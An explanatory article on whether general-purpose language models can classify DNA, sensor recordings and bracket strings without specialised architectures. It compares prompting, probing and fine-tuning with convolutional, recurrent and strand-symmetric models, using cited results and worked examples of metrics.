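# Can general-purpose language models classify structured sequences without specialised architectures?

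## What is structured sequence classification, and what makes a model generic?

Sequence classification means giving one label to an ordered series of symbols or measurements. The series is a structured sequence when the label depends on the pattern its elements form and has little to do with everyday meaning. Geneticists do this when they sort stretches of DNA by function, and cardiologists when they sort heartbeats into normal and abnormal. Compilers do a version of this when they reject code for a missing bracket. Researchers have usually built a separate model for each kind of data. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, offer an alternative because they accept any string of characters, so anyone can paste in a DNA fragment and ask for its class.

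Three toy inputs give the flavour of the task:

| Input | Label | Competing label |
|---|---|---|
| `GGGCTATAAAAGGC` (DNA) | promoter | enhancer |
| `0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9` (acceleration) | walking | sitting |
| `([])` (brackets) | valid | invalid |

A promoter is the region where a cell starts copying a gene, and an enhancer raises a gene's activity, often from far away. The sequence TATAAAA is a well-known promoter signal, but many promoters lack it and it appears elsewhere by chance, so a classifier that detected it perfectly would still make mistakes. By contrast, a few lines of code can determine with certainty whether a string of brackets is valid. For example, `([])` is valid and `([)]` is not, although they contain the same four characters.

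Real inputs are much longer. The promoter task in *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a set of DNA questions for chatbots, uses fragments of 400 letters. The sensor recordings in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) are 128 to 4,000 time steps long.

### How a transformer reads a sequence

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design originally made for machine translation that has since spread to many other uses. In training, the model learns one narrow task, predicting the next piece of text from the text so far.

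A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The splitting rules come from ordinary text, so they suit English best. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Numbers can come out worse, because the same digits may merge or split depending on their neighbours, and DNA letters clump together in a similar way. Schumacher and colleagues used a workaround from earlier forecasting research. They wrote every value as separate digits at a fixed precision, so the series 1.0, 20, 0.33 became "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3".

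The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers learned in training. It also needs information about each token's position, because the comparison between tokens described next depends only on their content. The simplest scheme adds a second learned vector for each position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that training supplies many examples of early positions and few of late ones, so the vectors for late positions may be poor, which could cause problems with long sequences.

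Attention comes next, and it is a weighted average. For each position $i$ the model multiplies the vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by how well that position's key matches the query, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\text{score}_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\text{score}_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

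Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. Suppose training has shaped the matrices so that the query of a closing round bracket matches the key of an opening one. For the last character of `([])`, the scores against the four positions might then be 2, 0, 0 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, and dividing by their total gives the opening round bracket a weight of about 0.71 and every other position just under 0.10. The output at the closing round bracket is therefore mostly information about the opening one.

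A real layer runs many such averages in parallel, each with its own matrices, then passes every position separately through a small feedforward network and adds the results to the incoming vector. Developers stack dozens of these layers. Only attention moves information between positions. In a language model it moves information only forward, because the model is trained to predict the next token and can't be given that token in advance. So only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole sequence. The final step turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the most probable next token may well be a label.

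### What "generic" covers

Nothing in those formulas is specific to words, DNA or heartbeats. Any position can use information from any earlier one, and the model learns from the data alone which connections matter. The designers of a specialised model may build in a filter that slides along the sequence to detect short motifs (a convolution), or the fact that the two strands of DNA carry the same information. Assumptions like these, built into a model's structure rather than learned from examples, are called its architectural priors.

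A model can be specialised through its training data as well as its architecture. Moment, one of the baselines in Schumacher and colleagues' study, is also a transformer, but its developers pretrained it on time series from many fields. The DNA models that Long and colleagues describe learned from billions of nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and their developers then add an output layer for each task. A general-purpose language model is generic in both its architecture and its training data, which is mostly text and code. If a chatbot fails on DNA, transformers may be unsuited to DNA, or this one may have had too little of it in its training data, and the two problems have different remedies.

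### Four ways to get a label out of a language model

The method that takes the least work is a zero-shot prompt. The user describes the task, pastes in the sequence, lists the possible labels and reads the answer. The model gets no labelled examples and its weights don't change. A good score means that every step works, from reading the tokens to naming the class. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the network may contain no useful information about the class, it may contain that information but fail to express it, or the prompt may have been poorly worded. Wording matters a good deal. Schumacher and colleagues had another model write ten paraphrases of their prompts, and the best and worst differed by 0.088 on average, when the mean score was only 0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1.

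Adding a few solved examples to a prompt makes it few-shot. The weights still do not change, and whatever the model picks up disappears when the conversation ends. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that examples mainly convey the task and the answer format, because even examples with wrong answers can help. If that is right, a few examples should do little when the hard part is recognising the pattern, and results on sensor data are consistent with this. When Schumacher and colleagues put two examples per class in the prompt, the average score fell slightly for all three models: Llama from 0.174 to 0.163, Mistral from 0.340 to 0.321, and Qwen from 0.290 to 0.280. With 100 test recordings per dataset, it is safer to conclude that the examples didn't help than that they did harm. These were also open models of 11 to 32 billion parameters from 2024 and 2025, well behind the strongest models of late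 2026.

A linear probe classifies sequences without using the model's answer. The researcher runs the frozen model on each sequence, saves the vector at the last token of some layer, and trains a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) on those vectors and their labels. If the probe succeeds, a flat boundary in the vector space separates the classes. On six sensor datasets, Schumacher and colleagues' probes averaged between 0.61 and 0.67, while direct prompting of the same three models scored between 0.15 and 0.26. They conclude that prompting understates what the models represent. That seems right, but the probes learned from labelled recordings, nearly 35,000 in one dataset, and the prompted models had none. The gap therefore reflects both information that prompting failed to draw out and what the probes learned from the labels.

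A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers, and Schumacher and colleagues do not claim that it does. They think their probes may rely on fairly crude cues such as the signal's range or rhythm. A failed probe is weak evidence too. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that leaked into training data, states the consensus that a negative result shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property off at that point in the network. Probing also requires access to the internal vectors, so outside researchers can probe only models whose weights are public.

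Fine-tuning adapts the model most, by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to each as the product of two thin matrices, giving $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts its 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536 numbers in $B$ and $A$.

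Fine-tuning is often the natural choice for building a working classifier, but it is poorly suited to testing what the model knew beforehand because it changes the model. Many published systems also add trained layers, which could account for their results. To credit the pretraining on text, a researcher has to train the same architecture from random weights on the same labels and show that it performs worse than the pretrained model.

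### Scores, and what chance looks like

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. Following an example in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025), if 95 of 100 heartbeat recordings are normal and 5 are abnormal, a program that always answers "normal" gets 95% accuracy but misses all 5 abnormal recordings.

Class-balanced accuracy repairs this by computing the share of correct answers within each class and averaging the shares. The lazy program gets 100% on normal beats and 0% on abnormal ones, so 50%. Macro F1 takes false alarms into account as well. For each class $c$,

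$$F1_c = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}_c}{\text{predicted}_c + \text{actual}_c}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over classes. The lazy program scores 2 × 95 / (100 + 95) = 0.97 on the normal class and 0 on the abnormal class, which averages to 0.49. Compare a real detector that catches 4 of the 5 abnormal beats and raises 10 false alarms:

| | Always "normal" | Real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
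| Class-balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Accuracy ranks the useless program first, and the other two measures reverse the order.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that class-balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, stays the same when a class becomes more or less common in the test set, provided the classifier makes the same kinds of error within each class. Macro F1 can change under the same conditions. Two different formulas are also called "macro F1", and they can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions. The formula above, which Schumacher and colleagues also use, averages the F1 scores of the classes.

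Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. For class-balanced accuracy with $n$ classes, it is exactly $1/n$, whatever the guessing strategy. For macro F1, it is at most about $1/n$ and often lower, so it is worth computing for each dataset. Over Schumacher and colleagues' six datasets, uniform guessing averaged 0.296 and always naming the majority class averaged 0.195. Prompted Llama averaged 0.150, below both. On the seven-class dataset of lightning and similar events, it scored 0.036, which matches the majority-class score to three decimals, as would happen if the model gave the same answer every time.

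Raw percentages from different question formats can't be compared directly, because chance scores differ. On *GenomeQA*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six models that Long and colleagues tested in late 2025, got 66% on yes-or-no questions and 61% on questions with four options. The 61% is more impressive, because guessing earns 50% on the first format and 25% on the second. Small margins over chance also need care, because random guessing on 500 yes-or-no questions will score between about 46% and 54% about 95% of the time.

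### What a fair comparison needs

A user choosing a tool wants to know how a language model compares with the specialised alternative, not only whether it beats chance. Both must be tested on the same items, since accuracy depends on the mix of classes and the difficulty of the items. Schumacher and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same datasets. Their best probe averaged 0.672, while three models built for time series averaged between 0.758 and 0.791. Long and colleagues compare their chatbots only with one another and with guessing, so their results show that the models extract something from raw DNA, but not how far they trail a DNA model. The split between training and test items also matters. If recordings of one person appear on both sides, a trained classifier can do well by recognising the person.

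A model may also score well by using something other than the pattern, and shuffled inputs are one control for this. For some of their questions about splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message, Long and colleagues made the negative examples by scrambling real sequences while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. The real and scrambled versions therefore have the same share of G and C, which a model could otherwise use as a shortcut, and only longer motifs can distinguish them.

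Probes need controls because a probe is a trained classifier and can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels that only the probe itself could learn. They call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the random one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a version of this to artificial strings. On parity (whether a string has an even or odd number of ones), probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50% while the real ones reached nearly 100%. On bracket strings the figures were about 24% and 100%, so the probes were clearly detecting something the networks had computed. For comparisons between two sets of items, *Excess Separability* also requires building the strongest possible classifier from their surface differences alone and measuring how much of the result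 it reproduces.

Random weights are another control, and a humbling one. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that even random features carry a good deal of information that a probe can decode. A network that has learned nothing still turns different inputs into different vectors, and with enough labels a classifier finds usable differences among them. Schumacher and colleagues replaced Llama's weights with random ones and trained the same probes. With digits and a plot of the signal as input, the random network averaged 0.583, not far below the 0.611 of the trained Llama. With digits alone the random network was ahead, 0.572 to 0.547. With the plot alone it collapsed to 0.172 while the trained model reached 0.678. So pretraining plainly helped Llama with pictures of a signal, and there is no sign that it helped with the numbers. (They tried only one random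 network, so the small gaps mean little.)

The remaining concern is that a model may have memorised the answers. Language models train on much of the public web, which also contains many test sets, a problem known as data contamination. A model that recognises a famous gene or protein can also recite its label without analysing the sequence. Bracket strings are the easiest to test because a program can generate new ones. For biological data, a tester can remove names and identifiers from the prompt, use sequences published after the model's training ended, or alter an item without changing its class and check whether the answer stays the same. If the developer has published the training data, the tester can search it for the test items.

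## What do specialised architectures assume about their data?

People who build a model for one kind of sequence usually know something about it before they see any labels. A geneticist knows that a protein can bind the same short stretch of DNA wherever it lies in a fragment, and that every fragment has two strands. Building such knowledge into a model makes some functions impossible or harder to learn. This reduces the data needed for training when the assumption is true and reduces accuracy when it isn't.

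### Convolution: a pattern counts wherever it occurs

A convolution slides one small detector along the sequence:

$$y_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k \cdot x_{i+k}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at position $i$, $K$ is the length of the detector, $w_k$ are its weights and $y_i$ is its score when it starts at position $i$. For DNA, programmers usually write each letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Each $w_k$ then holds four weights, so a detector for a 15-letter motif has 15 × 4 = 60 weights. The network uses the same 60 weights at every position. A 400-letter fragment has 386 places where the motif could start, so a network with a separate detector for each place would need 23,160 weights, plus training examples that show the motif at every place.

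If the motif moves ten letters to the right, the high score also moves ten places, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. Many classifiers then keep only the largest score. That score depends on whether the motif occurs but not on where, so it is invariant to shifts.

Convolution also assumes that patterns are local, because one layer combines only $K$ neighbours. Designers widen a model's reach by stacking layers and by spacing out the inputs of each detector, which is called dilation. In *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models*, Bo, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a DNA model from detectors of length 9 with spacings of 1, 1, $d$, $d^2$ and $d^3$. With $d = 4$, five such layers cover 1 + 8 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 689 letters, against 41 without dilation. They found that the best reach differed between tasks in the same benchmark. Performance improved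 with a wider reach on most tasks but got worse on three tasks about histone marks (chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around). They suspect that some of these marks depend on very local sequence.

Assuming that position doesn't matter can also be wrong. Some bacterial promoters contain an UP element, a stretch rich in A and T that works only upstream of the other promoter signals. A model that keeps only a detector's highest score across all positions would score a promoter with the element in the wrong place as highly as a correct one. More flexible models don't necessarily do better. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) compared the log-likelihoods that three DNA models gave to sequences with the element in the right and the wrong place. Sequences with the element in the wrong place scored higher by 0.55 under Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from all domains of life,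 and by 0.75 under the smaller model Caduceus. Under HyenaDNA, sequences with the element in the right place scored higher by 0.46. Removing the element had a much larger effect, about 1.5 to 3.7. Evo 2's result is more informative because Caduceus and HyenaDNA were trained on the human genome, which has no such elements.

### Recurrence: the past fits into a fixed-size summary

A recurrent network reads one element at a time and updates a state, which is a list of numbers whose length never changes. State-space models are a recent family of this kind, and their basic update is linear:

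$$h_{t+1} = \bar{A} h_t + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t$$

The state $h_t$ is all a recurrent model keeps of the past. For 10,000 letters, a recurrent layer makes 10,000 updates, while attention compares about 50 million pairs of positions. A recurrent model also needs only constant memory to generate a sequence, whereas a transformer has to store keys and values for every earlier token (Schmidinger, Schneckenreiter et al., 2024, *Bio-xLSTM*).

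The drawback is that the influence of earlier inputs fades. If the state is a single number and $\bar{A}$ is 0.9, each step shrinks the existing state by a tenth, so after 50 steps an input has about 0.5% of its original influence. This suits data in which recent events matter most, but is a poor fit for a gene whose enhancer lies 100,000 letters away.

Mamba, the state-space design behind several DNA models, lets the rate of forgetting depend on the input. In the simplest case, with a one-number state, its update becomes

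$$h_{t+1} = e^{-\Delta_t} h_t + (1 - e^{-\Delta_t}) B_t x_t$$

and the network computes $\Delta_t$ from the current element. If $\Delta_t$ is 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old value and nearly ignores the new element. If it is 3, the state keeps 5% and the new element takes over. Training can therefore teach the network to pass over filler and hold on to a motif. Schmidinger and colleagues' networks use two separate numbers, one for how much to keep and one for how much to add. In either design the state has a fixed size, so the network has to learn what to discard.

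### Time series: shape, timing and scale

Convolution suits sensor recordings, as it suits DNA, because a pattern such as a walker's step looks similar whenever it occurs. One well-known method, ROCKET, doesn't train its detectors. It draws 10,000 of them with random weights, lengths and spacings, and runs each along the recording. It keeps two numbers per detector, the largest score and the share of positions with a positive score, and uses labels only to train a linear classifier on the resulting 20,000 features. The probe on a Llama with random weights also did fairly well with random features, but ROCKET's features have the shift assumption built in.

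Elastic distances make a different assumption, namely that two recordings belong to the same class if one becomes the other after some local stretching. The classic example is dynamic time warping. For two series $a$ and $b$, a program fills a grid with

$$D(i,j) = (a_i - b_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

and reads the distance from the last cell. Take $a$ = 0, 0, 1, 0 and $b$ = 0, 1, 0, 0, the same spike one step apart. Comparing them point by point gives a squared distance of 2. Warping gives 0, because the program can match the first two zeros of $a$ to the first zero of $b$ and then line up the spikes. A new recording then gets the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. All this helps when people perform the same gesture at different speeds. It hurts when the speed is the class, as with a heart that beats normally but too fast, so users often limit how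 far the program may warp.

Designers also choose the time scales a network covers. The main spike of a heartbeat lasts about a tenth of a second and a breath lasts several seconds, so some networks run short and long filters side by side, for example over 10, 20 and 40 time steps. Transformers for time series often use patching, which groups consecutive readings into one token on the assumption that a single reading means little without its neighbours. With patches of 16, a recording of 4,000 steps becomes 250 tokens, and the number of pairs that attention compares falls from 16 million to 62,500.

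Patching loses some of convolution's shift equivariance, because shifting the input by one step changes the contents of every patch. DNA models that read six letters per token have the same problem. GATTACAGATTA splits into GATTAC and AGATTA, but without its first letter it starts with ATTACA, and neither original token remains. *Caduceus* (Schiff, Kao and colleagues, 2024) takes single letters as input for this reason.

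### Strand symmetry: two spellings of one molecule

In double-stranded DNA, A pairs with T and C with G, and the strands run in opposite directions. To get the reverse complement of GATTA, swap each letter for its partner, which gives CTAAT, and read the result backwards: TAATC. A sequencing machine typically reads one of the two strands at random, so either spelling may end up in a dataset. If a label describes the whole molecule, for instance whether a certain protein binds it, a correct classifier must satisfy

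$$f(\mathrm{RC}(x)) = f(x)$$

for every sequence $x$. That is invariance. If the output has one value per position, the values should come out in reverse order, which is equivariance.

Ordinary convolution does not treat a DNA motif and its reverse complement as equivalent. A detector for GATTA that scores one point per matching letter gives GATTA 5 but its reverse complement, TAATC, only 2. Zhou, Shrikumar and Kundaje observe in *Towards a Better Understanding of Reverse-Complement Equivariance for Deep Learning Models* that, for a standard network, learning a motif and its reverse complement is as hard as learning two unrelated motifs.

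Mallet and Vert, in *Reverse-Complement Equivariant Networks for DNA Sequences*, worked out what a network needs in order to have the symmetry exactly. They proved that a linear layer respects both shifts and strand reversal if and only if it is a convolution whose filter $\kappa$ satisfies

$$\kappa(-x) = \rho_{\text{out}}\, \kappa(x)\, \rho_{\text{in}}$$

where the two matrices $\rho$ describe how the input and output channels change when the strand flips. In the simplest case the channels come in pairs that trade places. Every detector then has a twin with the same weights in reversed and complemented order, and 60 stored weights find a 15-base motif on either strand. The theorem also allows channels that keep their value under the flip and channels that change sign. In their experiments, networks did best when three quarters of such channels were of the kind that keeps its value.

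### Four ways to obtain the symmetry

| Method | Same answer for both strands? | Runs per sequence in use |
|---|---|---|
| Augmenting the training data | Not guaranteed | 1 |
| Averaging both strands | Guaranteed | 2 |
| Consistency penalty | Encouraged | 1 |
| Weight sharing | Guaranteed | 1, with both orientations inside each layer |

The easiest approach is augmentation, which trains the network on both a DNA sequence and its reverse complement with the same label, but the network often generalises only in part. Ma (2025), in *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, fine-tuned three pretrained DNA models on 18 tasks, replacing each training sequence with its reverse complement half of the time. Averaged over families of similar tasks, the predicted class still changed for between 4% and 15% of the test sequences when the model read the other strand.

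Averaging replaces $f$ with $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(x) + f(\mathrm{RC}(x))\right)$. Since the reverse complement of a reverse complement is the original sequence, $g$ gives the same answer for both strands for any $f$. Averaging needs no access to the weights, so a user could apply it to any model that returns a probability, including a chatbot.

Zhou and colleagues compared ways of handling the two strands of DNA on simulated sequences, the binding sites of three proteins, and base-by-base binding profiles of four others, training every network with ten random seeds. A network trained on the two strands as separate examples, with its predictions averaged only afterwards, came first or second on every task. Averaging during training as well was never better. They argue that this averaging hides errors from the training process. If the true value is 5 and the network predicts 8 for one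 strand and 2 for the other, the average is exactly right, so training changes nothing. With separate examples, training corrects both predictions. The results on real data fit this explanation, since networks averaged during training did at least as well on the training set but no better on new sequences. On the simulated data, they did worse on both the training set and new sequences.

Averaging a network's predictions over both strands may help partly because averaging any two noisy predictions tends to improve them. Mallet and Vert tested this by averaging two ordinary networks trained from different seeds. For two of three proteins, the result was not significantly different from averaging one network over both strands. A single network with the symmetry built in did better than either, and averaging two such networks did better still.

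A consistency penalty adds a term to the training objective for disagreement between the strands:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(\mathrm{RC}(x))\big)$$

The first term is the usual error on the label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For classification, Ma's $D$ is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities agree. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the same class give a divergence of 0.54. Ma proves that when the label is the same for both strands, the best possible predictor is already consistent, so its penalty is zero.

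Ma's results favour the penalty, mainly for its accuracy. Ma reports that the penalty consistently produces fewer changes of class than augmentation, but the paper's table shows fewer in only 6 of 12 comparisons (three models, four families of tasks). On the Matthews correlation, a score from −1 to 1 with chance at 0, the penalty beat augmentation in all 12 comparisons and averaging in 11. The averaging baseline was weak, however, because Ma applied it to models trained on only one strand, whereas Zhou and colleagues' recommended version trains on both.

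A network can also satisfy a penalty of this kind by responding similarly to many different inputs. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) applied a similar penalty, without any task labels, to the internal vectors of DNABERT-2, a DNA transformer with 117 million parameters. The vectors for the two strands became identical, but the model's response to single-letter changes fell by two orders of magnitude. Raju tried only one setting, and in Ma's version the label error works against this loss of sensitivity.

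### Weight sharing in Caduceus

Caduceus is a family of small DNA models built on Mamba. Its basic layer, BiMamba, runs Mamba over the sequence and over a reversed copy, flips the second output back and adds the two outputs, so every position receives information from both sides. The two runs share most of their weights. BiMamba handles only direction, so Schiff and colleagues offer two variants for strand symmetry.

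Caduceus-PS (for parameter sharing) has the symmetry in every layer:

1. The model turns each letter into a vector. It does the same for the reverse complement of the sequence, turns that result back into the original orientation, and joins the two vectors at each position into one with two halves.
2. Each layer splits the vectors into their halves. BiMamba processes the first half as it stands.
3. The same BiMamba, with the same weights, processes the reverse complement of the second half. The layer turns the output back and joins the halves again.
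4. In pretraining, the model predicts hidden letters. Its output layer scores both halves with the same weights and adds the scores, after reordering them so that A lines up with T and C with G.
5. For classification, the model averages the two halves, which turns equivariance into invariance.

Let $M$ be BiMamba and $R$ the reverse-complement operation on internal vectors, which reverses the order of both positions and channels. A layer maps the halves $(a, b)$ to $(M(a),\ R\,M(R\,b))$. If the input is the other strand, the halves arrive as $(R\,b,\ R\,a)$, and the layer returns $(M(R\,b),\ R\,M(a))$, which is the reverse complement of the first output. The same holds for any number of layers and any weights, so the model has reverse-complement symmetry before training.

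Caduceus-Ph (for post-hoc) is a plain stack of BiMamba layers with no strand symmetry built in. It is trained on both strands in pretraining and again in fine-tuning. To classify a sequence, it runs once on each strand and averages the results, which makes its predictions symmetric.

Schiff and colleagues also trained a version without either mechanism. The comparison is fairly clean because all three models have about 470,000 parameters and saw both strands in pretraining. Across eight DNA fragment classification tasks, mean accuracy was 86.2% without the mechanisms, 86.6% for Caduceus-Ph and 86.9% for Caduceus-PS. Caduceus-Ph leads if one small, noisy dataset of mouse enhancers is excluded, where scores varied by about 6 points between seeds. With or without that dataset, the symmetry adds less than one point beyond augmentation on these tasks.

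### When the assumption is wrong

Some labels depend on the strand. When a cell copies its DNA, it builds one new strand continuously and the other in short pieces, and Ma names replication as a process for which models with built-in strand symmetry are unsuitable. Ma also ran a control with a deliberately wrong prior. The task was to tell whether a promoter belongs to a gene on the plus or the minus strand, with about 63,000 training sequences. Reading the other strand should reverse the answer, so a network that always gives both strands the same answer could do no better than chance.

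As expected, the penalty hurt performance. The Matthews correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the Nucleotide Transformer, one of the three models, and from 0.41 to 0.32 for HyenaDNA. The Nucleotide Transformer should have reversed its answer on every sequence, but it did so on only 63% without the penalty and 27% with it.

Invariance fails here, but a designer can often replace it with the correct rule. For this task the rule is $f(\mathrm{RC}(x)) = 1 - f(x)$, where $f$ is the probability of "plus". Mallet and Vert's sign-changing channels can express it, and Ma notes that relabelling the outputs would make the penalty usable again. Protein and RNA sequences differ because they are single chains, so the reverse complement of an RNA is a different molecule.

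Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, give a formula that separates exact symmetries from approximate ones:

$$\mathcal{E}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x,g}\Big[\Delta\big(F(\alpha_g x),\ \tau_g F(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the network, $\alpha_g$ transforms the input, $\tau_g$ is the matching change in the output, and $\Delta$ measures the difference. In an exactly equivariant network the error is zero for every input, whatever the weights. Soft equivariance means only that the error is small on the inputs and transformations tested. Their method gives a general network several transformed views of each input. On photographs rotated by quarter turns, it lowered a normalised version of this error from 0.983 to 0.831, still far from zero. For DNA they tested only reversal, without swapping the letters. This turns GATTA into ATTAG, which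 is a different molecule, so the test provides little evidence about strand symmetry.

Strand symmetry follows from chemistry, so it can be exact. Locality, fading memory and tolerance for stretching are rules of thumb that hold for many patterns but not all. It makes sense to build these in as preferences rather than strict constraints, because a network can learn to override a preference with more data, but more data won't help a network that can't represent the right answer.

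### How much data a correct prior saves

In theory, if a label stays the same under a group of $|G|$ transformations, a model with that symmetry built in should need roughly $|G|$ times fewer examples. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on an artificial task. Points lie on a flat ring, and their labels alternate around it in $n$ petals, so rotating a point by $1/n$ of a circle never changes its label. The symmetric network averages its output over all $n$ rotated copies of a point. Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

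With 12 petals, the symmetric network needed 400 examples and an ordinary network of the same size needed 6,400, which is 16 times as many. Theory predicts 12 times. The exact ratio is uncertain because the training sets doubled in size at each step, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples in a replication, and a rerun with finer steps was inconclusive. Adly calls the study exploratory.

Its controls are more informative. A network that averaged over the wrong angles scaled clearly worse than the one with the right angles, and Adly trusts this finding most. It also looked worse than the network with no symmetry, but the uncertainty there is too wide to be sure. An ordinary network trained on all the rotated copies failed to reach 80% with three or more petals in the main experiment. When it also averaged over the copies at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly, because the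 two perform the same computation in this design.

The estimate helps explain why strand symmetry gives such modest gains. It pairs each sequence only with its reverse complement, so the expected saving is a factor of two, and augmentation can capture part of that. Convolution saves much more because a shift can put a motif in hundreds of places. Mallet and Vert's experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks to predict where three proteins bind, with ten seeds each, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network ranks a random positive above a random negative. Their best symmetric network led an ordinary one with augmentation by about 0.3 percentage points on the full data and by about 1 point with only 1,000 training sequences.

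With enough data, some designers now prefer to leave symmetry out of the architecture. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this shift in large generative models for science, where data augmentation has performed about as well as built-in equivariance, with simpler code and less computation. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules and dropped the rotational equivariance built into AlphaFold 2's architecture.

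Scale alone doesn't guarantee that a network learns a symmetry. Raju tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which has no strand symmetry in its architecture. The test measures the similarity between the model's internal vectors for every pair of sequences, does the same for the reverse complements, and correlates the two sets of similarities. The correlation was about 0.88 on real human DNA but only 0.14 to 0.21 on random DNA. Shuffling real sequences while keeping the count of each pair of neighbouring letters recovered 97% of this difference. Most of the apparent symmetry therefore comes from composition, since a sequence rich in G and C has a reverse complement that is equally rich in them. However, random DNA is far from anything Evo 2 saw in training, and a classifier trained on the model's vectors with both strands might still give consistent answers. Caduceus scored above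 0.999 on real DNA with fewer than 8 million parameters.

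## Can a language model classify time series from a prompt?

In most published tests, a language model that receives a raw sensor recording and a list of classes does little better than guessing. Researchers disagree about whether the model can't find the pattern in the input or finds it but fails to turn it into the right label. How the recording is presented in the prompt affects both steps.

### Signals as digits, signals as pictures

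With two decimals per value, the digit encoding described earlier turns [1.0, 20, 0.33] into "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3". Each digit normally gets its own token, so the three readings take 12 tokens, ten for the digits and two for the commas.

At that precision, a 500-step signal with values below 10 needs 500 × 4 = 2,000 tokens, and six channels of the same length need 12,000. Real data can need more. Liu, Liu and Prakash (2024) found in *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* that a single reading usually took more than 12 tokens, so 500 steps would need more than 6,000. One underwater recording of 4,000 readings took up to 60,000 tokens.

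Writing a time series as digits causes problems besides length. The digits carry no time stamps, so the model has to count commas to work out how long a heartbeat lasted. Channels follow one another in the text, so two movements from the same instant can be hundreds of tokens apart. Liu and colleagues asked several language models which features they would use for each task, and most of the answers were sensible. For heart recordings, the models proposed the shapes of particular waves and the intervals between them, which are easy to see on a chart but very hard to extract from a list of digits. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* that small amounts of noise also degrade forecasts made from digit prompts.

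The alternative is to plot the signal and give the plot to a model that accepts images. At GPT-4o's low-resolution setting, a plot uses 85 tokens however long the signal is. The axis restores the timing and a colour legend separates the channels, but a small image can't show all 4,000 readings.

The choice of plot matters too. Liu and colleagues first asked the model to choose between a plot over time and a plot of frequencies and to list the features to look for, then sent it the plot with that list. One task was to detect the call of the right whale, a short rising whoop. GPT-4o got 70.0% right without labelled examples when given a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment. It got 50.0%, which is chance, when given digits, and did about as badly with an ordinary line plot and no planning step. Plots helped less on other tasks. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 37.5% in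 classifying six everyday activities and stayed at 33.3%, the level of guessing, in classifying muscle disease.

### Prompts and probes on the same recordings

Schumacher and colleagues compared prompts with probes in a paper published in January 2026, taking five of their six datasets from the same sources as Liu and colleagues. In each prompt, they gave the model an expert role, the answer options and hints (such as that laptops usually draw less power than desktops), and told it not to explain its answer. They tested Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion), and trained the probes on the models' activations from the same prompts.

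The table gives macro F1 for Llama with digits and plot together. Moment is the pretrained time-series model introduced earlier.

| Task | Steps × channels | Classes | Test items | Llama, prompt | Llama, probe | Random weights, probe | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop or laptop, from power use | 720 × 1 | 2 | 250 | 0.356 | 0.640 | 0.573 | 0.660 |
| Muscle disease | 1,500 × 1 | 3 | 47 | 0.175 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
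| Activities, body sensors | 128 × 6 | 12 | 7,929 | 0.033 | 0.406 | 0.369 | 0.671 |
| Activities, smartphone | 206 × 3 | 6 | 2,947 | 0.111 | 0.723 | 0.592 | 0.878 |
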